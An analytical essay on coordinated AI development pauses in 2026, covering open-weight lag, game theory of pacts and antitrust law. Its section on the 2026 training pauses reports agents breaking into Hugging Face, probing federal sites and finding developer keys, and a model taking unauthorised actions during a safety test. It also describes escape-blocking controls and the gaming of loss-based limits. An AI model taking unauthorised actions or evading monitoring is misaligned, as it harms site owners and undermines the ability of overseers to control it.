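*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, using an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka checked when a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. On the day Moonshot published Kimi's weights, the lag was only 64 days.

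The gap in hacking ability is wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Some of the underlying scores come from only a few tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put the gap at four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

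Public tests may also understate how far the followers lag, since developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. All of these figures compare released models, and as Raschka points out, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they didn't release. Three months is therefore probably a low estimate of the best Chinese model's lag.

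None of this covers Google, which keeps its best models closed, but Raschka's method works for it too. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September and Google publicly released the equally capable Argon on 13 October, so Google was about six weeks behind on that day, assuming no earlier model had reached the same score.

### How much time a pause would buy

Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI stop improving their models today, while everyone else continues at the same pace and the nearest follower is L months behind. No model better than today's best appears for L months. After that, the follower sets the frontier, which stays L months behind where it would have been without the pause. A pause of T months therefore delays the frontier by T or L months, whichever is shorter.

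With Google as the nearest follower, a two-company pause would delay the frontier by about six weeks. If Google joined, and SpaceXAI and Meta were no closer to the frontier than Moonshot, the pausing companies' lead (L) would be 93 days, and a pause starting on 3 December 2026 would stop holding back the frontier around 6 March 2027. Extending the pause by another year would not delay the frontier any further. Both delays are much shorter than the one or two years Amodei hoped for.

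The calculation assumes that followers would keep their pace without the leaders, but they might not. One reason is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A paused leader would presumably keep selling its existing models, so followers could go on learning from them until they caught up. After that, they would have nobody left to copy and would have to pay for the next advance themselves. Suppose a follower starts three months behind and slows to half speed once it catches up. In the remaining nine months of a one-year pause, it would make four and a half months' worth of progress, so the pause would delay the frontier by seven and a half months instead of three.

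Chip controls would work differently, because a shortage of chips slows a developer from the start. The present lag already reflects US export controls on the chips China can buy, so only tighter controls would change the result. If they immediately halved Moonshot's speed, Moonshot would need six months to catch up, and a one-year pause would gain nine months, provided no other follower caught up sooner.

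The half-speed figure is an illustration, and the available trends don't suggest that open-weight developers are slowing down. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, but that the length of task they can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At that pace, open models would catch up in about 3.1 months if closed models stopped improving.

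### The China objection

A common objection to an American pause is that China would use the time to get ahead. Raschka's figures partly support this, since they imply that a Chinese company would match the best American model after roughly three months. If that company followed Moonshot's usual practice, it would also publish the weights. Chinese open models can already be used to do serious damage. In an Epoch experiment described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human input, for about $1,000 each.

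But matching a frontier that has stopped is easier than moving it forward, and China's shortage of computing power should matter more once its developers have caught up. Interconnects regards the idea that China will "assuredly" catch up as too simple, and sees the long-run question as more about economics than ability. Chinese developers have a lot of users but earn little from each. A pause of a few weeks would also be much less risky than an open-ended one, since the American companies could resume before anyone had passed them.

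Amodei's preferred policy, pacing, has the same limit but takes longer to reach it. If the leaders moved at half speed and a follower three months behind kept going at full speed, the follower would catch up after six months. By then the frontier would be three months behind where it would otherwise have been, the same delay as with a full stop. The United States can keep its lead, as Amodei promised, only if the Chinese developers slow down too.

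### How many companies would have to stop

The table gives the delay from a long pause, assuming that every member keeps to it and everyone outside carries on at the same pace. Whether members would keep to it is a separate problem. The table includes SpaceXAI and Meta with the other large American developers as a precaution, since either could be closer to the frontier than Moonshot.

| Companies that pause | Countries | Nearest company outside | Approximate delay |
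|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | US | Google | 6 weeks |
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta | US | Moonshot | 2 to 3 months |
| The same five, plus Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | US and China | Amazon | 6 months |
| All nine, plus Amazon | US and China | Unclear | More than 6 months |

Gaining a full year, the least that Amodei hoped for, would probably require all ten companies to pause, and some way of dealing with anyone who trained further from weights already published. Tighter chip controls could considerably reduce the number of companies needed. If the controls halved the Chinese developers' speed from the start, the five American companies could gain about six months from a one-year pause, because Amazon would catch up by then and carry on. If Amazon paused too, the six could gain about nine months.

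## Would rivals keep an agreement to slow down?

A pause delays frontier development only while its members keep to it, and each of them would have a reason to cheat. A developer that secretly kept training while its rivals paused could release a better model than any of theirs. The US government currently seems unlikely to hold the companies to a deal. President Trump told reporters in September that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). A pact would therefore have to be self-enforcing, with each company expecting to gain more from keeping it than from breaking it.

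### The prisoner's dilemma

In July Axios described the companies' position as "the classic prisoner's dilemma", a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Here cooperating means restraint and defecting means racing. Economists label the four payoffs T (the temptation to race alone), R (the reward when both restrain), P (the punishment when both race) and S (the "sucker's payoff" for restraining alone), with T > R > P > S. The numbers in this table are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

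| One company's payoff per period | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company restrains | R = 6 | S = 0 |
| Company races | T = 10 | P = 3 |

A company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 10 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 3 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 3 each, although they could have had 6 each if both had held back.

If the two companies play only once, neither has any reason to show restraint. But AI companies compete month after month, so each can punish the other later. Suppose both promise restraint, and each plans to race forever if it discovers the other racing. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight a company gives to the next period's profit relative to this period's. Let L now stand for the number of periods a company can race before its rival finds out.

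A company that keeps the pact gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A company that cheats gets T for L periods and P in every period after that, which is worth

[T(1 − δ^L) + Pδ^L] / (1 − δ).

Keeping the pact is at least as good as cheating when R ≥ T(1 − δ^L) + Pδ^L, or, after rearranging, when

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the numbers in the table, the right-hand side is 4/7, or about 0.571. If δ is 0.9, restraint holds if detection takes five periods, because 0.9⁵ is about 0.590, but fails if it takes six, because 0.9⁶ is about 0.531. If a period is a month, the honest company has to catch the cheat within five months. That could be difficult when the cheating is a training run that lasts for months inside a rival's data centres.

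S doesn't appear in the condition because the cheating company never receives it. It still affects whether anyone signs, since the honest company gets S in every period until it discovers the cheating.

### Two companies or ten

Sacks's duopoly has a real advantage here. In the textbook model of a cartel, n identical firms share a monopoly profit equally. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one period, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. In the notation above, T is the whole profit, R is 1/n of it and P is zero, so with detection after one period the condition becomes

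δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two firms need a δ of at least 0.5 to sustain an agreement, five need 0.8 and ten need 0.9, because each member's share shrinks as the cartel grows while the gain from cheating stays the same. Larger cartels must also detect cheating sooner. With a δ of 0.9, an agreement between two firms can hold even if cheating goes unnoticed for six periods, but the limit is two periods for five firms and one for ten.

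An AI developer that raced ahead wouldn't take the whole market overnight, so the exact thresholds don't apply to AI. But agreements probably still get harder to keep as more companies join, which is a problem for a voluntary slowdown because longer delays need more companies. A pact between Anthropic and OpenAI would be the easiest to keep, but it would delay the frontier by only about six weeks before Google caught up. A one-year delay would probably take ten companies in two countries, and that pact would be the most likely to fail.

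### What the simple model leaves out

Small changes to the assumptions have large effects on how long a delay the two-company pact can survive.

| Assumption | Threshold for δ^L | Longest delay the pact survives |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers, δ = 0.9 | 0.571 | 5 periods |
| Slowing down protects the leaders' profits (R = 8) | 0.286 | 11 periods |
| Outsiders erode the benefit of restraint (R = 4) | 0.857 | 1 period |
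| The cheat keeps part of its lead after discovery (5 instead of 3) | 0.800 | 2 periods |
| The cheat keeps a lead worth 6 | 1 | None |
| A 10% chance each period that the game ends (δ = 0.81) | 0.571 | 2 periods |

The cheat's lasting lead is probably the most serious of these. In an ordinary cartel, a price war can take away whatever the cheat gained. But a company that has secretly trained a much better model keeps it after being caught, and can use it to build the next one. If that lead is worth as much as mutual restraint, the pact will fail however patient the companies are. A chance that the game ends also weakens the pact, because punishment deters only if there is time left to carry it out. People who expect AI to start building its own successors soon should therefore have rather little faith in a pact that relies on future punishment.

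As developers outside the agreement catch up, restraint becomes less valuable every month, and the agreement acquires an approximate end date. If both leaders know that a follower will overtake them in March, neither has anything to lose by speeding up again in February. Each can foresee this, so neither can rely on the other's restraint in January, and the same reasoning extends back to the first day. In practice, uncertainty about the date might keep the agreement in place for a while.

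The more companies profit from slowing down together, as they would in a cartel, the easier they will find it to keep their agreement. This is uncomfortable for the agreement's supporters. Olson reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (2026) that Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have repeatedly pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the frontier companies could lock in their lead.

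Companies may also disagree about the danger. One that thinks racing is safe will value mutual racing (P) almost as much as mutual restraint (R) and see little point in a pact. One that is frightened enough might prefer restraint even if it could get away with racing. Suppose it values racing alone at only 5, below the 6 it gets from mutual restraint, with the other payoffs unchanged. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If p is the probability that the rival shows restraint, restraint is worth 6p and racing is worth 5p + 3(1 − p), so the company should choose restraint whenever p is at least 0.75. It would need reassurance that its rival will hold back more than it would need a threat of punishment.

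Anthropic seemed to put itself in this position in June, when it offered to support a pause if others verifiably joined. But Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that each company may think it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. Fear of AI can then make a company race harder if it mostly fears AI built by others.

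Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield made a similar argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They agreed that competition tempts companies to spend too little on safety, but thought that the payoffs could change. They listed five things that make cooperation more likely, shown here with the notation above: trust that the others will cooperate (a high p), a large shared benefit (a high R), a small loss from cooperating alone (a higher S), a small gain from defecting alone (a low T), and a large shared loss if everyone defects (a low P). Proposals can be sorted by which of these they change. Outside evaluators, for instance, raise p but don't reduce T.

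### Why a close race could be worse

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models a single race between several teams to build a powerful AI, with no repeated play or punishment. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

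Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by Δ. If the leader's safety level, meaning its chance of avoiding disaster, is s, the follower has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to overtake. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 60%. If the teams are level, safety falls to zero.

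Armstrong and his co-authors found that adding teams can increase the danger, which supports the case for a duopoly. But in their model, a duopoly is much more dangerous when the two teams are equally capable, and in October Epoch gave Anthropic's and OpenAI's best AI models the same score. The model's assumptions are extreme: one race decides everything, the teams can't make deals, and each unit of safety gained always means a unit of speed lost.

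The model's other surprising result is that the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. In the repeated game, by contrast, the pact depends on information, but this is information about whether rivals are complying. A company is reassured to learn that a rival has stopped training, but may hurry if it learns that the rival is nearly level. A good verification scheme would therefore reveal as much as possible about compliance and as little as possible about who is ahead, though in practice the same data often show both.

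### The training pauses of 2026

Companies that have slowed down so far have each decided to do so on their own, so there is no public record of an agreement being tested. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking all developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead notes that no developer paused.

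Three years later OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Nolan dates the pause to August and Condon dates it to July, possibly because Altman had mentioned it before the company formally announced it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* adds that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of risk in the company's safety framework. Altman said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

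A few days earlier Anthropic had said that the safeguards in its risk report made it unnecessary to pause its most capable models. Around the start of September it disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. It did so because of two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. The model had continued to treat its environment as a simulation even after receiving evidence that it was on the live internet.

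Both companies used the time to add controls. Nolan reports that OpenAI's new monitoring alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and halts the work automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, and the company now cuts off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

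OpenAI paused work again on 25 September, this time stopping the training of its latest models. Hours earlier it had disclosed that agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. Some found developer keys for a Department of Education system, and others reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as AI developed.

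No incident prompted Anthropic's next delay. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and that more than 100 technical employees moved from advancing the frontier to projects such as alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026).

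These pauses disprove the strongest pessimistic claim, that competition makes it impossible for a leading developer to stop even briefly. But they are weak evidence that rivals would keep an agreement. In the summer each company was mostly reacting to its own agents' behaviour, and would have had reasons to stop and fix the problem even without a competitor. Anthropic also seems to have disclosed its summer pause only afterwards, so OpenAI could hardly have been responding to it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

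It is hard to find a rival that followed. Olson reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX all endorsed a possible pause over the weekend of Amodei's September essay, but Nolan had counted only two leading developers that had stopped any training. Google released a new model in early September and a much stronger one in October. It must have begun work on both earlier, so the releases don't prove that it ignored the pauses, but they don't suggest a slowdown either. On 1 December Gangwar was still asking whether anyone would join Anthropic.

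The companies have copied each other's disclosures more readily. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's access for outside evaluators, and in early December Anthropic published a record of its training progress within two weeks of OpenAI publishing one. A company gives up something by disclosing, but much less than it would by leaving its computers idle. This fits the game theory fairly well, since rivals match each other where T − R, the gain from defecting while the other cooperates, is small.

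Anthropic's six-week delay is about as long as Google's lag behind the leaders in October, so it could erase most of Anthropic's lead over Google if Google doesn't delay too. But Anthropic had just released the highest-scoring model on Epoch's index, and waiting is least risky for a company when it is ahead. A better test would be whether Anthropic would extend the delay after a rival overtook it.

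### The stock market

During the summer both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, reportedly at valuations of around a trillion dollars or more. Olson reports that by mid-September people expected Anthropic to seek $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. The price of the shares depends on expected growth, so even a short delay at the wrong moment could be expensive. In the notation above, a coming sale raises T and lowers δ, because a few months of good results then matter more than the years after them.

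Global markets dipped on the Monday after the four companies endorsed a possible pause, as investors saw the danger to growth. In July Axios estimated that about 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of American wealth was in those shares. A long slowdown would therefore hurt many people who have never worked for an AI company, and some of them would presumably press the companies or the government to end it.

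Yet both companies were preparing to go public when the summer pauses happened. An agent that hacks a stranger's servers is bad for a share sale too, and prospective investors may have welcomed visible caution. Staff also put pressure on the companies. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more of its researchers without a pause. Amodei also relies on competition for staff in what he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

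These incentives favour short pauses that a company can advertise. Nolan describes the two companies as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing down so much that they lose customers. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and he calls a handful of unrestrained companies competing for customers and investors "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

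Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Amodei announced the six-week delay eleven days later. This could mean that a listed company can still slow down, or that the delay had to wait until investors had paid, and the date alone doesn't show which. A better test would be whether a listed company still holds back a product after a few weak quarters, when shareholders ask why its competitors are selling one and it isn't.

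### What a pause has to specify

Anthropic's June post said that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". It should also specify a measure, so that companies know exactly what they are limiting. This could be the computing power used in a training run, the finished model's score, or the use of AI in research. A limit on any one of these would leave companies free to increase something else.

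Felstead describes the most developed scheme, which comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. The developers then investigate and reduce the danger, and resume work once their models meet safety thresholds set in advance. In one version, each company decides for itself under public pressure. In another, all the companies sign an agreement. In a third, each company contracts separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses.

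The 2026 pauses had triggers but mostly lacked the other parts of such a scheme. OpenAI's condition for resuming in September was its own confidence, which no rival could check. A fixed date is much easier to verify. An evaluator inside Anthropic could confirm that pretraining hadn't started before January, or that 14 days had passed before a new model joined the research effort. But a date isn't necessarily connected to safety, since the danger may remain in January or the company may have dealt with it earlier. A condition based on safeguards makes more sense, but it needs a judge the companies trust to decide whether a company has met it. Sacks's complaint about METR's ties to Anthropic shows that such a judge may be hard to find.

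The checker also has to be quick, because the whole calculation depends on L. A checker based inside the company with access to its training logs could notice a forbidden run in days, which would be fast enough in the illustrative game even for a fairly large group. Outsiders could perhaps help too. Google and SpaceX, which supply Anthropic with computing power, could probably see whether the machines were busy, but not whether they were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

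### OpenAI's proposed limit and Anthropic's reply

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure and published the company's scores on it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. The developer takes text that the model hasn't seen and records the probability p that the model gave to each actual next token. The average of −ln p is the loss, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.693 and a perplexity of 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

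Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, turned the idea into a policy proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. Altman and Brockman cited OpenAI's September pause as an example of restraint "at a real competitive cost", and argued that without shared rules cautious developers would fall behind.

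The proposal has a measure and a rough condition for moving on. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In the repeated game, those omissions matter more than the choice of measure, because nothing deters cheating without a checker and a penalty.

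One advantage of perplexity is that a developer knows it before the later stages of training, so an evaluator could spot a breach before the model was finished. It also reflects improvements in efficiency, which a limit on computing power would miss. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ operations, much less than outsiders had assumed. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure for many kinds of pacing, in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026).

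Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but saw three problems with basing a limit on loss.

The first problem with a limit on loss is that loss measures only how well a model learns to predict text in pretraining, and ignores the reinforcement learning that follows. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, between about 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit on how low loss could go would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, the more capable model.

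Kaplan also thinks a limit would be easy to evade. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the argument that a developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some of the recent incidents.

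The objection about reinforcement learning is well supported, but it doesn't make a limit useless. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026), Ivanov estimated that open-weight models with the same perplexity have improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave similarly, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, and companies under a cap would probably put more effort into methods the cap didn't restrict. Still, slowing to half speed would be a substantial change, and roughly the kind of pacing that Amodei wants.

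Evasion is the more damaging problem for a pact between rivals. If a company can make its loss look worse at will, its competitors may never discover that it has cheated, and no δ below 1 is high enough to sustain the pact when L is unlimited. An evaluator with access to the training data and code could make evasion harder. Companies are also hard to compare, because Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text and in different units. Only the shapes of their curves are comparable, so outsiders can't tell which company a common limit would stop first, and both companies have a stake in that.

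Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade safety monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together, these are closer than loss to what people fear. But a developer can score a finished model only after building it, and could hold back some final training to keep the score low. The speed-up of research is especially hard to measure, because nobody can observe how fast the same researchers would have worked without AI.

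Kaplan therefore wants outside auditors inside the companies to verify the figures for models that only the companies can use. OpenAI's proposal has no one to do this checking. But stronger checks make the arrangement look more like a contract among competitors. Felstead warns that the commitments, notices, verification and penalties that make a pause work would also prove in court that the companies had agreed to restrict competition.

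## Antitrust law: when a joint slowdown is an illegal cartel

American competition law lets a company acting alone improve its products as slowly as it likes, so a developer can spend an extra year on a model or abandon it. But an agreement between competitors to slow down can be illegal. Sacks overlooks this difference in the fourth step of his argument, where he claims that Anthropic and OpenAI can stop without any suspension of antitrust law.

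### What the Sherman Act forbids

The main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the rule only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to prove that the companies had an agreement and that it restrained competition unreasonably.

An agreement doesn't have to be written down, but similar behaviour alone doesn't prove one. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers complained that the regional telephone companies had all kept out of one another's territory. The Supreme Court found the complaint inadequate because each company had its own reasons not to expand. Plaintiffs need further evidence of an agreement, called a "plus factor". A common one is behaviour that would make no business sense unless rivals did the same. AI developers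 have been unusually open about how much a pause depends on their rivals. Anthropic wrote in June that pausing alone would achieve little, and plaintiffs could cite that statement if the company ever paused at the same time as a rival.

Once a plaintiff has proved that an agreement exists, the court uses one of two main tests. Under the per se rule, agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output are illegal whatever their purpose, and the companies may not defend them by arguing that they are beneficial. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition, the companies try to show that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can respond that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

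*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists who can sue over an illegal pact: the Justice Department, which alone can bring criminal charges, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys-general and private plaintiffs. Private plaintiffs recover three times their losses, and each conspirator is liable for the whole sum. Anthropic and OpenAI together were taking in roughly $131 billion a year in autumn 2026. If a jury decided that a year-long pact between them had made their customers pay 1% too much, a figure used here only for illustration, the overcharge would be about $1.3 billion and the award about $3.9 billion, all of which the plaintiffs could collect from either company. A company's lawyers have to consider sums like these before they let anyone sign a pact.

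### A pause as a limit on output

*NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) is the case that worries antitrust lawyers most. The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which runs American college sport, had limited how many football games each university could televise. The Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn price-fixing and output limits between competitors without further inquiry, "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". Felstead points out that a coordinated pause takes the same form, because rivals would agree to hold back their own products.

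The same case offers AI companies some hope, because the Court applied the rule of reason instead of the per se rule. The association still lost, but the Court accepted that sports teams can't play without agreeing on some rules. AI companies would struggle to make that argument, since they develop and sell models without agreeing on anything. They could more plausibly argue that judges have too little experience of safety pauses to condemn them without examining their effects. Courts have sometimes hesitated to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar arrangements.

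An agreement not to develop something removes future competition, and governments have acted against companies for holding back technical progress as well as finished goods. So it probably wouldn't help Sacks to reply that superintelligence doesn't exist and therefore has no output to restrict. But damages would be hard to work out for a product that nobody has ever sold.

### Safety as a defence

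In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already chosen competition, so the engineers could have argued that their rule promoted it, but not that competition itself was dangerous. The Court reasoned similarly in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), when it refused to give college sport special treatment for its social aims.

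An AI company that defends a pause by saying that racing is dangerous is making the kind of argument the Supreme Court rejected in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), where engineers said that competitive bidding endangered public safety. A stronger defence is that the agreement makes the market work better. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Court required a fuller analysis of a dental association's limits on advertising, because patients can't easily check a dentist's claims and the limits might have protected them from misleading ones. AI companies could likewise argue that customers can't tell whether a model is safe, and that a shared test lets them buy with more confidence. This is a reasonable defence of a common test before release, but a much weaker defence of a halt in training, because a halt leaves customers with no new models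 to buy.

Felstead thinks a court might still be more charitable to AI because the possible harms are catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who never bought the product. That is a strong moral argument for a pause, but the rule of reason generally counts only benefits to competition in the market concerned. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a November poll of antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, one respondent feared that once agencies weighed safety against competition, they would have to weigh many other social goals too.

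### The four versions of coordinated pausing

The legal risk depends heavily on how the companies arrange a pause. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, if one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the others pause as well. The scheme has four versions, and in 2025 Felstead estimated the antitrust risk of each.

In the purely voluntary version, each developer pauses under public pressure and nobody promises anything. Felstead sees little antitrust risk in this because there is no agreement.

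Felstead considers the antitrust risk considerable if the developers instead sign a contract to have their models tested, tell each other about failures and pause together. They would be agreeing to cut back research and supply, so the per se rule could apply.

Another version replaces the contract between rivals with a shared auditor. Each developer separately agrees to let the auditor test its models, and to pause if its own model or another developer's fails. Felstead finds this more defensible, especially if the auditor is independent and the tests leave no discretion. But one company's failure would still hold back another's products. Courts have also found conspiracies among companies that dealt only with a go-between. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the retailer had organised a boycott through separate deals with toy makers, who joined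 on the understanding that their rivals would too. Developers that hired the same auditor on the same terms would run a similar risk.

In the remaining version, a law requires the pause, and a company that obeys it does not violate antitrust law. Either Congress or a state could probably pass such a law, because the Supreme Court exempts private conduct from antitrust law when a state clearly orders and actively supervises it.

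OpenAI's charter has for years included its own promise to pause. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. Felstead notes that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but that the other company would presumably have to agree to the help. The promise is too vague to create much legal risk today, but it would create more if OpenAI ever met with a rival to put it into practice.

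### Why a workable pact is easy to prove

A pact between rivals lasts longer if its members can quickly detect and respond to cheating, but nearly everything that helps them do this would also help a plaintiff. The signed commitment is itself the agreement that a plaintiff would have to prove. A notice that a model has failed its tests gives competitors sensitive information about a future product. Inspections suggest that the companies expected something of one another, and a penalty suggests that they thought the promise was binding. Felstead calls this the "real quagmire". A vague understanding would be harder to prove, but its members could rely on it less.

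Outside evaluators may solve part of the problem. If every developer admits them whatever its rivals do, and the evaluators publish what they find, each company can learn whether the others are still training without promising them anything. Anthropic's own offer in September was unconditional in this way. Companies also don't need a contract to punish a rival, because the punishment in the repeated game was to start racing again, which any company is free to do. The antitrust risk would return if a company told a rival that it would hold back only while the evaluators' reports showed the rival doing the same.

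This would still be weaker than a pact. The companies couldn't negotiate a common limit or share their plans privately, and neither could object if the other changed its mind.

### When car makers held back cleaner engines

Governments have twice acted against car makers for jointly holding back technology that protects people. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 not to compete over devices that reduce smog. They had agreed to share their pollution-control patents and, according to the complaint, also agreed that none of them would install a new device before the others were ready.

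The government alleged that, in one episode, the companies agreed to tell California they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. They fitted them to 1966 models after the state approved devices from independent suppliers. The companies denied the conspiracy but settled that autumn. The settlement banned them from restraining one another's work on pollution controls and required them to offer royalty-free licenses to the patents they had shared. Because the case never went to trial, no court decided whether the agreement was illegal.

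In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million. Daimler had also taken part but escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. From 2009 to 2014 the companies' engineers had discussed a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. They agreed on the size of the fluid tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills, and assured one another that none of them would clean exhaust better than the law required. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based entirely on a limit to technical development. Meeting the legal emissions standard was no defence, because the companies had agreed not to compete to exceed it. The Commission accepted some of their cooperation, such as a common design for the filler neck.

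### Delaying safety and delaying danger

The car makers held back a technology that would have protected people, while an AI pause would hold back one that might hurt them. The two are nearly opposite morally, but the legal difference is smaller, because in both cases competitors agree not to use a technology they could have used, and since the engineers' case American courts have been reluctant to consider whether the public is better off without the technology.

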